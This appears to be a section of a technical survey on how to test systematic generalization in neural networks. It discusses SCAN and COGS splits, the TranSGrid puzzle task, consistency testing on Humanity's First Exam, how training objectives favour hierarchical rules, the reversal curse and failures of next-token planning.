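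The random-walk model has thousands of overlapping intersection patterns. Its position signal weakens when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination, which almost never happens in training. The pattern for another intersection can then override the correct one, and the model chooses a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual location. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

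They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The model placed both routes at the correct intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. So for this model, failing the test doesn't show that the map is incoherent. The criticism still applies to the models trained on the two kinds of shortest path.

Other researchers have changed the training objective. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns at once improved compression and the handling of detours in models trained on shortest paths. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a model on random walks and had it also predict its own next internal state. The model had a compression score of 0.71 and a map closer to the real one. Beckmann and colleagues compared this method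 with ordinary training in a smaller random-walk model. It raised the share of streets they could recover from 81.9% to 94.8%, but raised success with detours only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

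## When a test measures systematic generalization

A test measures systematic generalization only if every less systematic rule that the model could have learned would fail it. Counting legal moves in the tall version of Connect Four doesn't meet this condition, because playing at random is enough to pass. Vegner and colleagues argue that neither success nor failure on a task is evidence about a model's representations until researchers have shown that the task requires a given level of systematicity.

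To put the condition in symbols, let f* be the intended rule and T the source of the test inputs. Then for every less systematic rule f that fits the training examples and that the model could have learned,

$$\Pr_{x\sim T}[f(x)\neq f^*(x)] \text{ must be large.}$$

Whether a test meets the condition also depends on the training data, because the training examples determine which rules fit. Nobody can list all the rules a neural network might learn, so researchers think of plausible alternatives and check that each would fail the test, though they may overlook one.

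### SCAN and its random split

The best-known test of this kind is SCAN, a miniature language of commands. Lake and Baroni (2017) used it in *Generalization without Systematicity* to test the recurrent networks of the time, which read a command one word at a time and then produce a sequence of actions.

| Command | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
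| jump around left | LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP |
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP |
| run and jump | RUN JUMP |
| run after jump | JUMP RUN |

The language has 13 words. A command without "and" or "after" names one of 34 actions, such as "walk" or "look around right", to be done once, twice or three times. That makes 102 short commands. Joining any two of them with "and" or "after" gives another 2 × 102² commands, for a total of 20,910.

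Lake and Baroni first split the commands at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. The best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. A network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% of the rest right.

But a much less systematic rule would also pass. A program could store the 102 short commands in a table, each with its actions, and have rules only for joining two entries with "and" or "after". It would have no rule for "twice", so "jump twice" and "run twice" would be unrelated entries. It would still handle all 20,910 commands if each short command occurred somewhere in training, which a random split nearly guarantees. When Lake and Baroni put only 2% of the commands in the training set, every short command in the test set also appeared in training, about eight times on average. Vegner and colleagues therefore suspect that the random split requires only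 weak systematicity, Hadley's lowest level, in which each word has already appeared in its position during training.

### Keeping "jump" out of longer commands

In a held-out split, the researchers choose which combinations to remove from training. For SCAN's "jump" split, they trained networks on the bare command "jump" and on every command that doesn't contain the word, then tested them on the other 7,706 commands that do. The table of short commands now lacks 20 entries it needs, such as "jump twice" and "jump around left". This split rules out the table because it can answer only the 326 test commands (4%) in which each "jump" stands alone on its side of "and" or "after".

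| Split | Kept out of training | Best accuracy | Level required, according to Vegner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% of commands, at random | 99.8% | Weak |
| Length | Commands that need 24 or more actions | 20.8% | At least quasi |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" inside longer commands | 90.3% | Strong, without nested sentences |
| "Jump" | "Jump" inside longer commands | 1.2% | Strong, without nested sentences |

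The last two splits have the same design but very different results. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the answers in the training data. The action LTURN is part of the answer to "walk left" and many other commands, so the networks were often trained to produce it in longer sequences, but JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump".

A score of 90% on "turn left" doesn't mean that the networks had learned the rule. Lake and Baroni examined the errors of one run and found that all 45 involved "turn left" or "turn left thrice" joined to another command. The network interpreted "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left", although almost anyone who understood the first command would understand the second.

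One can also object to the "jump" test because nothing in the training data indicates that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk", so a learner has little reason to treat them alike. To meet this objection, Lake and Baroni added longer "jump" commands to the training set. With four of them, accuracy on the remaining ones was 4.1%. It rose to 15.3% with eight, 70.2% with sixteen and 89.9% with thirty-two. A learner that applied a general rule as soon as it recognized "jump" as a verb would have improved all at once.

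### Simple strategies that pass SCAN

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, objected that a network can do well on SCAN without composing anything in an interesting way. It can move a pointer along the command and translate word by word, with a little counting for "twice" and "thrice", and it doesn't need to consider the actions it has already produced.

They tested this by removing the connection that tells a network which action it has just produced. They also reversed the task, so that the network receives actions and must produce a command, and called this version NACS. In NACS, the correct next word depends on earlier output. Four left turns can be correctly described as either "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", but a network that has written "turn around left" must then stop. The figures below are for a GRU, a recurrent network similar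 to an LSTM, with attention over the words or actions in its input.

| Split | SCAN, intact | SCAN, connection removed | NACS, intact | NACS, connection removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 51.2% |
| "Turn left" | 59.1% | 90.8% | 55.9% | 16.9% |
| "Jump" | 12.5% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| "Jump", with eight longer examples | 88.0% | 99.0% | 21.9% | 3.2% |

Removing the connection improved the network's scores on two of the SCAN tests but more than halved them on the reversed versions. A high SCAN score is therefore weak evidence of how a network will do on even a closely related task. The objection is weaker for the original "jump" split, where the simplified network scored 0.7%. It is also debatable whether translating part by part is unsystematic, since the correct rule for SCAN works largely that way.

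The results also show how much a failure can depend on how researchers train a network. With eight longer "jump" commands in the training set, Bastings and colleagues reached 88.0%, while Lake and Baroni had reached 15.3%. In a small translation test, networks trained on "I am daxy", with an invented adjective, had to translate eight new sentences containing "daxy" into French. Lake and Baroni's network translated one correctly, while Bastings and colleagues' GRU averaged 70.8%.

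Specialized methods later solved the "jump" split. In *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021), most variants of one such method reached 99% in at least one run, though conventional networks still struggled. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021) warns that an architecture tailored to SCAN can easily do worse on general tasks, but adds that an ordinary model can gain the abilities SCAN tests without this loss if its designers take care.

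Other researchers have tried to design splits by calculation instead of intuition. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) proposes two measures, each between 0 and 1, of how much the training and test sets differ. The first measures the difference in how often individual parts occur, and should be low. The second measures the difference in how often combinations of parts occur, and should be high. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, point out that the calculation uses only the inputs or only the outputs, not the relation between them. It can therefore confirm that the combinations are unfamiliar, but not that a less systematic rule would get them wrong.

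### COGS and the form of the answer

In COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, a model must turn an English sentence into a logical formula. For "A cat rolled Lina", the formula has three parts. The first, `cat(x_1)`, introduces a cat, and the other two identify this cat as the one who rolled and Lina as the one who was rolled. The number in `x_1` is the position of "cat" in the sentence, counting from zero. One COGS test uses phrases such as "the cake on the table", which appear only as objects in training ("Emma ate the cake on the table") but are subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned").

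In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) collected results for nine models from earlier papers. All nine scored 0% on this test, but between 53% and 99% on using single words in new ways. Neural networks seemed able to recombine words but not phrases.

Wu, Manning and Potts suspected that the format of the formulas was partly to blame. COGS counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected formula symbol for symbol, even though many different formulas express the same meaning. They therefore changed the format without changing the meaning. For example, they shortened "x_1" to "1" because the letter and underscore carry no information. In one of the single-word tests, a name such as "Paula" appears in training only by itself, and the model then has to handle it as the object of a sentence. A Transformer's accuracy on this test rose from 62.4% to 81.1%.

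That change did little for the tests with whole phrases, where the numbers in the formulas were a problem. When "the cake on the table" moves to the front of a sentence, its formula contains familiar numbers in positions where they never appeared in training. The numbers are only labels, so renumbering them consistently doesn't change the meaning. Wu and colleagues joined training examples into longer ones and rearranged sentences and formulas without changing their meaning. Even basic models then began to succeed on the phrase tests.

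A model can fail COGS even if it combines the meanings correctly, because it has trouble writing them in the required notation. So a failure is evidence of unsystematic generalization only if a model that combined the parts correctly would have passed. ReCOGS, the revised test, comes closer to meeting this condition because the numbers in its notation no longer depend on word positions. It was still very hard for models, so the original notation had not caused all of the difficulty.

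Changing the format can also make a test too easy. Another team had removed the numbered labels altogether, and scores rose sharply. But their notation turns "A zebra needs to walk" into a formula meaning that a zebra needs a zebra to walk, and the second zebra could be a different animal. Part of the improvement came from leaving out a difficult feature of the original meanings.

Researchers also disagree about whether the cake test is fair to the model. According to *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019), a split is fair if a specified baseline learner would master the task from the training set. The baseline is given the division of each input into parts, and it memorizes what each operation does to each kind of part in the training set. It would fail the cake test because no phrase of that form is the subject of a verb in the training set. Moisio and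 colleagues consider this standard too strict. They note that the 2019 paper sometimes presents it as sufficient for fairness and sometimes as necessary.

The COGS training set also fits a language in which only grammatical objects can contain "on the table". So if a network fails the cake test, this shows that its inductive bias differs from the one the designers wanted, not that it overlooked evidence in the data.

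### When the parts interfere with each other

In SCAN, the command specifies the actions and their order. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that such tests leave out two difficulties, since the parts don't affect one another and the model doesn't have to work out which parts to use. Their task, TranSGrid, includes both. A model receives two 6 × 6 boards of digits and must produce a sequence of moves that turns one into the other. Each move shifts a row or column by one place (the last digit wraps round to the start), swaps a row or column with its neighbour, or rotates a 2 × 2 block by a quarter turn. A program carries out the moves, and any sequence that produces the target board counts as correct.

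Overlapping moves can nearly cancel out. Take the corner of a board below, rotate the left block clockwise, rotate the right block clockwise, and then rotate the left and right blocks back in that order:

$$\begin{matrix}1&2&3\\5&6&7\end{matrix}\;\to\;\begin{matrix}5&1&3\\6&2&7\end{matrix}\;\to\;\begin{matrix}5&2&1\\6&7&3\end{matrix}\;\to\;\begin{matrix}2&7&1\\5&6&3\end{matrix}\;\to\;\begin{matrix}2&1&3\\5&7&6\end{matrix}$$

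As a result, 1 and 2 have swapped places, and so have 6 and 7. Four random moves change about 19 of the 36 cells on average, but these four moves change only 4 cells. Someone who saw only the first and last boards would see little evidence of the individual moves.

Qi and colleagues trained seven Transformers, with about 1 million to 88 million parameters, on 30 million problems. They made each problem by applying one to nine random moves to a random board. Their ordinary test uses the same procedure with one to twelve moves. The TranSGrid test set has the same range of lengths, but three-quarters of its 4,800 problems contain one to three patterns like the one above, drawn from a list of twelve. Each pattern uses three to five moves and leaves only two to five cells changed.

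Such patterns are rare in training because the procedure picks each move independently. We estimate from the sampling probabilities that the four moves above should occur in a row, anywhere on the board, less than once on average in all 30 million problems. A typical three-move pattern should occur about 175 times. A model could therefore reach a low training loss with a method that works on thoroughly scrambled boards but fails when moves mostly cancel, and the ordinary test would not reveal the failure.

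| Test set, largest model | Solved on one try | Solved within eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| TranSGrid, all problems | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| TranSGrid, 1–4 moves | 95.9% | 98.4% |
| TranSGrid, 5–8 moves | 54.3% | 65.2% |
| TranSGrid, 9–12 moves | 15.8% | 21.3% |
| Variant: moves kept apart | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Variant: all but the last move given | 65.3% | 78.4% |

Length alone doesn't explain the gap. A quarter of the problems in the ordinary test need more moves than any training problem, and that extra length accounts for most of the errors there. On new random problems with one to nine moves, the same model solved 97.7%. But it solved 54.3% of the TranSGrid problems with five to eight moves, all within the training range. The drop to 15.8% on the hardest problems is less informative, because three-quarters of them are longer than anything in training.

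Qi and colleagues then simplified the task in two ways. In one variant, they kept the moves on separate parts of the board so that the moves hardly affected one another. They left problems of ten or more moves unchanged. The largest model solved 78.4% of the problems, almost the same as on the ordinary test. It could handle new combinations of moves as long as the moves didn't interact.

In the other variant, they gave the model every move but the last, which makes the task more like following a SCAN command. Qi and colleagues report that performance returned to roughly the ordinary level, but it did so only when the model had eight tries. On a single try the model solved 65.3%, closing less than half of the gap. Allowing eight tries is also more lenient here than in the full task, because the model has to guess only one move. The evidence that interaction makes the task hard is therefore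 stronger than the evidence that having to find the moves does.

The models had to write out their moves without trying any on the board first. A model might correctly predict what every move does and still fail because it can't search through enough sequences. TranSGrid shows that success on randomly generated problems can hide a large weakness, but it doesn't fully separate weak systematic generalization from weak planning.

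### Language models with unknown training data

All these experiments rely on knowing exactly what was in the model's training data. Wu and colleagues trained their networks from scratch for this reason, since pretraining could have included the combinations they wanted to hold out. Outsiders can't check the training data of most current language models. If one of these models answers "jump around left twice" correctly, it may have derived the answer from the parts of the command, or it may have been trained on SCAN itself, which has been on the internet for years.

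Ordinary English may have taught a model what a test holds out, even if the model has never seen the test. Moisio and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Ahmad Jabbar and colleagues in which pretrained language models had no trouble with the COGS cake test. English text is full of subjects such as "the cake on the table", so the structure was not new to these models. Their success shows that they can interpret such sentences, which is what most users care about. It doesn't show which of Hadley's levels they have reached, because that depends on which words and phrases appeared in which positions in their training data.

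Failure is also hard to interpret. Two older pretrained models, BART and T5, were among the nine that scored 0% on the cake test. Their pretraining data presumably included many sentences with subjects of this kind, so the unfamiliar formulas are a more likely cause of their failure than the English.

Test writers can reduce the problem by writing new questions and keeping most of them private. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Each question has three close variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The variants need the same reasoning, but the right answer may differ. The exam has 136 of these groups of four, or 544 questions.

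The researchers tested 18 models, collecting six answers to each question from each model. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of a family's four questions four times. By this measure, the five models averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

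Some of this drop would occur even if errors were random. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time. The real figures are higher because errors tend to fall on the same questions. Repeating a question made little difference to the best models, which averaged 95.5% when they had to answer the same question correctly four times. Most of the drop came from requiring correct answers to all the variants.

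Among the twelve best models, failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others, although we would expect a model that lacked the tested ability to fail most of them. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of these models made any mistake, it got only one question wrong and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. Different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries on that question, and 11 on the other three combined. An evaluator who had asked only one of those three would have concluded that nearly all the models could do the task.

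Some of these failures have causes other than poor systematic generalization. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects that partly hide one another. A model that fails to detect a hidden object may still be able to count. On text-only questions, the nine best models got every question right in 83% to 97% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra's figure was 98.3% on the group of tasks that includes following symbolic rules and rearranging strings.

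Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier panel had got it wrong, so the scores probably understate how reliable models are on ordinary easy questions. They tested people only on the original questions, with one try each, so people's 90.8% accuracy doesn't measure how consistent they would be across the variants.

In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail. For instance, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed the key condition. The altered riddle distinguishes a model that remembers the answer from one that reasons from the conditions, because both give the same answer to the original.

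## When the training objective rewards the intended rule

A training example is *disambiguating* for two candidate rules if they give different answers on it, as remembering and reasoning do on the altered riddle. The more often such examples occur in training, the more the objective rewards the intended rule over a shortcut.

### How large the reward is

Let f* be the intended rule and g a shortcut, and suppose that every training label follows the intended rule. Let ε be the probability that the two rules disagree on an input from the training distribution P:

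$$\varepsilon=\Pr_{x\sim P}[g(x)\neq f^*(x)].$$

f* makes no errors, and g is wrong only where the two rules disagree, which gives it an error rate of ε. The objective therefore favors the intended rule by exactly ε. If there are two possible answers and careless labelling makes a random fraction η of the labels wrong, the difference shrinks to ε(1 − 2η).

If ε is zero, both rules get the same score, however much data we collect from the same source. The prompt abaa was a case of this, since no string in the aⁿbⁿ training data begins that way. If ε is positive but small, a limited training set may still contain no example that distinguishes the rules. With N random examples, the chance of this is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is 37% for ε = 0.001 and N = 1,000.

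A positive ε isn't enough if the learner also prefers simple rules. As a simple model of that preference, let C(h) be the complexity of a rule h, and suppose the learner minimizes its error rate plus λC(h), where λ sets how much complexity counts. The shortcut then wins if

$$\varepsilon+\lambda C(g)<\lambda C(f^*),\quad\text{that is, if}\quad \varepsilon<\lambda\,[C(f^*)-C(g)].$$

Suppose the intended rule has complexity 50, the shortcut has complexity 10, and λ is 0.001. The shortcut scores better on the training objective whenever ε is below 0.001 × (50 − 10) = 4%.

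| ε | Total for the intended rule | Total for the shortcut | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 | 0.010 | Shortcut |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.030 | Shortcut |
| 4% | 0.050 | 0.050 | Tie |
| 6% | 0.050 | 0.070 | Intended rule |

At ε = 2%, a million training examples would include about 20,000 that the shortcut gets wrong, and the learner would still choose it.

The total that Marty and colleagues used for their coloured digits, L(p) + N·D(p), has the same form. Dividing it by the number of examples, N, gives a complexity penalty with λ = 1/N. The penalty's weight therefore shrinks as N grows, which is why more data could move their networks from using colour to using shape. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining can help because a pretrained model has already learned much of the structure that a complex rule needs, so the rule adds less complexity.

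Language models minimize a logarithmic penalty rather than an error rate, which makes the reward for learning the intended rule larger. If there are two possible answers and the shortcut fails on a fraction ε of examples, a model that follows the shortcut everywhere does best by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 1 − ε. Its average penalty is −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε), or about 0.098 for ε = 2%.

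### Turning statements into questions

Developers also choose which predictions the objective scores. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) found that this choice can determine which rule a network learns, even when ε is zero.

The main task was to turn a statement into a question. For example, "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules produce this question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb (such as "does") to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb, "move". The rules give different questions for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move": the hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

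The training set had 50,000 statements paired with questions, all of which fitted both rules. It had another 50,000 statements for the model to copy unchanged, including sentences like the one about the walrus who doesn't sing, so that the model would be familiar with the form. The ordinary test used the same kinds of sentence as training. The generalization test used only statements for which the two rules produce different questions, and was scored on whether the first word of the question was right.

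Ahuja and colleagues used five tasks of this kind. They built the simple agreement task themselves and took the datasets for the other four from earlier studies.

| Task | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main verb's auxiliary |
| German questions | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main verb's auxiliary |
| Active to passive | Move the second noun to the front | Move the object to the front |
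| Past to present tense | Match each verb to the latest noun | Match each verb to its subject |
| Simple agreement (choose "swim" or "swims") | Match the verb to the latest noun | Match the verb to its subject |

They trained small transformers from scratch, with 12 to 25 million parameters, using five objectives. For English questions, these were:

- Language modelling: predict every word of the statement and then of the question, each from the words before it.
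- Sequence-to-sequence: one part of the network reads the statement and another writes the question. Only the words of the question count towards the loss.
- Prefix language modelling: a single network handles both sentences, but again only the words of the question count.
- Classification: read the statement and choose which of four auxiliaries should begin the question.
- Cloze completion: fill in blanks in the question at the places where an auxiliary could go.

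The experiments didn't include sequence-to-sequence training for simple agreement or cloze completion for the passive. Scores on the ordinary test were close to 100%, apart from slightly lower ones for classification on simple agreement. Scores on the generalization test varied widely, and only language modelling did well on all five tasks. Its average over five random seeds was about 75% on English questions and on changing tense. Some of these runs reached 100% and others scored much lower, so the objective made the hierarchical rule likely but not certain. The networks learned this rule long after they had mastered the ordinary test, a delay similar to grokking.

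Two other objectives each did well on one task: sequence-to-sequence on changing tense and prefix language modelling on the passive. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that the sequence-to-sequence models may not have learned the hierarchical rule for tense.

This helps explain why earlier researchers concluded that transformers lack a preference for hierarchical rules. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained transformers on the same kind of English questions with a sequence-to-sequence objective. The median transformer chose the hierarchical answer 0.03% of the time, less often than any recurrent network they tried. Shikhar Murty and colleagues reported the opposite in 2023, but they used language modelling and trained for much longer. Ahuja and colleagues also trained their sequence-to-sequence models for a long time, and none of the five runs on English questions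 reached 100%. A recurrent network also learned the hierarchical rule with language modelling but not with sequence-to-sequence training, so the effect isn't limited to transformers.

Both rules fit every question, but Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the objective still matters because phrase structure helps to predict the rest of the text. When the statement to copy is "My walrus that does amuse the dogs does move", a language model has to predict the second "does" before it has seen it, and "do" would be right if the verb went with "dogs". A sequence-to-sequence model reads the whole statement first and only has to copy the word. A follow-up, *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), supports this idea with its finding that models adopt the hierarchical rule when the training data often place one clause in the middle of another, as the walrus statement does.

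However, predicting the statement isn't always necessary. Prefix language modelling doesn't count the statement's words towards the loss, yet it matched language modelling on German questions and the passive with some network sizes, usually deeper ones. On English questions, three of five runs with 12 layers learned the hierarchical rule perfectly, and the average was 60%. This happened only when each word of the statement could draw on earlier words but not later ones, as in language modelling. These results suggest that language modelling was the most reliable of the five objectives, but they don't show that the others can't produce the hierarchical rule.

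### Two rules in one network

A network that scores 30% on the generalization test might have learned a blend of the two rules or might contain both separately. To find out which, Ahuja and colleagues took a language model that scored 30% after 15,000 training steps and switched off some of its attention heads, the units that carry information between positions. They left every other parameter unchanged.

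With heads chosen to fit 100 examples that require the hierarchical rule, the pruned network scored 100% on the generalization test. With heads chosen to fit the training data but fail on those 100 examples, it scored 0% on the generalization test and still 100% on the ordinary one. The same procedure found neither rule in networks with random parameters, which is evidence that selecting heads didn't create the rules.

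The linear subnetwork appeared after about 6,000 steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. Both remained at the end of training, though the full network had by then moved towards the hierarchical rule.

The team then added 10,000 disambiguating examples to the original 100,000, which raised ε from zero to about 9%. The full network generalized perfectly within a few thousand steps, and a search over 128 settings of the procedure found no linear subnetwork. When the team instead added examples that fit only the linear rule, no hierarchical subnetwork appeared. So the ambiguous data had allowed the network to keep both rules. The results for networks with a single head per layer don't fit this explanation. The procedure usually found neither subnetwork in them, although they averaged about 70% on the generalization test.

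### When the hierarchical rule is simpler

The linear rule for questions is easier to state, but a language model has to predict whole sentences. Ahuja and colleagues compared four kinds of grammar that generate sentences for the simple agreement task. A hierarchical grammar builds phrases inside phrases. A regular grammar adds one word at a time and matches each verb to the most recent noun. A flat grammar is a list of memorized sentence types, and a one-state grammar lets any kind of word follow any other.

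They scored each grammar G on the data D with Bayes' rule:

$$\log p(G\mid D)=\log p(G)+\log p(D\mid G)+\text{constant}.$$

The prior p(G) is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules, so it acts as the complexity penalty. The likelihood p(D | G) measures fit. The total in the table is the sum of the two, and a score closer to zero is better.

| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 sentence types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
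|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| Flat | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the regular grammar fits slightly better than the hierarchical one, but it needs 63 rules instead of 38, and the hierarchical grammar has the best total score. With only 12 types, the one-state grammar scores best. Transformers' behavior was consistent with these scores. Those trained on the 120 types matched the main verb to its subject almost every time, while those trained on the 12 types did so about half the time, which means they preferred neither rule.

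Matching the main verb to the first noun would also have given a perfect score on the varied data. To rule out this explanation, the team checked every verb in each sentence. The first-noun rule gets every verb right in 33% of sentences, and the transformers did substantially better.

This explanation rests on a correlation in one task with two datasets, and Ahuja and colleagues don't claim that the networks contain these grammars. They varied the data while keeping the objective fixed, so the comparison supports their account of language modelling but doesn't directly explain why the other objectives did worse.

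### Facts learned in one direction

Language modelling scores the prediction of every word, but only from the words before it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed a drawback of this in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, which means they trained the existing model further, on a small dataset of invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They then asked the model who directed "A Journey Through Time".

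For a fact of the form "A is B", the training loss is

$$-\log p(A)-\log p(\text{is }B\mid A).$$

The question about the director depends on the probability of A after B, which doesn't appear in this sum. A model could assign the correct name any probability without changing its loss on this fact, so ε is zero for the reversed question.

| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
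|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When asked in reverse, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The training set also contained facts about other invented people in both orders, which could have taught the model that such facts are reversible, but they didn't help. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. That comparison is less certain because nobody outside OpenAI knew which orders GPT-4 had seen in training.

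"A is B" is shorthand here. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping two terms doesn't always give a valid statement. For example, "every eagle is a bird" doesn't imply that every bird is an eagle, so a fair test has to use the inverse relation, such as "birds include eagles".

The models can make the inference when the fact is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same invented celebrities, and the model got almost no reversed questions right. It always preferred names that had been the answers to descriptions in training, whatever the new description was. When they put the whole dataset in the prompt instead, the model was almost always right. The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning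 was smaller with nonsense words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon".

They also found an exception to the reversal curse. Fine-tuning alone gave some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge about 110 categories. If a model learns that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the second fact gives it another, less direct way to connect eagles to birds. Fine-tuning still did worse than the prompt.

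Changing the training data can repair the failure. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write out reversals and other inferences from the training documents, then fine-tuned on both the documents and the inferences. Accuracy rose to about the level reached when the documents were in the prompt. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, keeping the words within names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. Both methods train the model to predict A from B.

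Other methods change the objective. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares two of them. One is masked language modelling, in which the model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The other keeps next-token prediction but first shows the model a copy of the sentence with some words hidden, then scores only its predictions on the full sentence that follows. If A is hidden in the copy, the model sees B before it has to predict A. In the paper's datasets, many facts appeared in both directions, and the test used facts that appeared in only one.

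| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Next-token prediction after a masked copy | A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-token prediction scored near zero. The last column shows that reversal failed completely when training never hid A, and so never required the model to predict A from B. For the last two datasets, the first two columns aren't a clean comparison of objectives, because the masked model was BERT, with 340 million parameters, and the other was Gemma-3, with 4 billion.

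Even the successful models appear to store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, though a more complicated link between them remains possible. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the internal activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. In the Gemma model, a simple classifier couldn't tell whether a step from a fact led to its reverse or to an unrelated fact.

So as of April 2026 the reversal curse persisted under plain next-token training, at least in models of this size. GPT-4's 33% dates from 2023 and may not apply to the strongest current models. A system can also avoid the problem by looking up the relevant text and putting it in the prompt. *Latent learning* (2025) proposes this as a general remedy for information that training leaves unused, and compares it to how people recall specific events.

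### Paths that a network doesn't plan

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a different kind of failure. A model receives a start, a goal and a shuffled list of links between numbered points, and must write the path from the start to the goal. The links form a star, with several arms leading out from the start. For example, the links might be 5→8, 3→7, 7→1 and 3→5, with start 3 and goal 8. The answer is 3, 5, 8.

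The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because only 5 leads to 8 and only 3 leads to 5. Working forwards, the model has to pick the right arm at the first step. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) notes that choosing this one token requires tracing the whole arm back to the centre.

During training, though, a next-token model receives the correct earlier points before it predicts each new one. Once it has 5, it can find the link that begins with 5 and copy the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

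Suppose there are five arms with four points each. The copying rule gets the last three points right every time and can only guess the first, so it is wrong on 1/4 × 4/5 = 20% of the points. Here ε is well above zero, and the objective does reward planning. But the reward depends entirely on the first token. To predict it, the network has to combine several backward steps, and if any of them is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess. If there were ten candidate operations for each of four steps, only one of 10,000 combinations would reduce the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that learning from the first token alone takes time exponential in the number of steps. The network could have learned the steps separately from the later tokens, but it has already found an easier way to predict them.

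They trained transformers and Mamba networks on 200,000 graphs. The networks fitted the training paths perfectly, but on new graphs with the same shape and d arms they found the right path only about 1/d of the time, as if they were picking an arm at random. Training for up to 500 passes through the data, to allow for grokking, didn't help. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Unlike a shortcut in the earlier sense, this failure shows up on an ordinary test, as long as the model has to write the whole path itself. If the test supplies the correct earlier points, the copying rule would still get 80% of the points right.

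Two changes supported this diagnosis. When the networks had to write the path backwards from the goal, even those trained from scratch solved the task. The researchers also replaced the earlier points with an uninformative token during training, so the networks couldn't copy them. The networks then learned to plan on some of the easier graphs, starting with the points nearest the goal, but on most graphs they couldn't even fit the training data.

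*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the failure as one of optimization, since it persists even with plenty of data. In April 2026, *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) again found a next-token model stuck at 1/d. Several newer objectives do solve the task:

- Predicting several tokens at once worked on a graph with two arms in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026). It failed on a graph with five arms of length five in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025).
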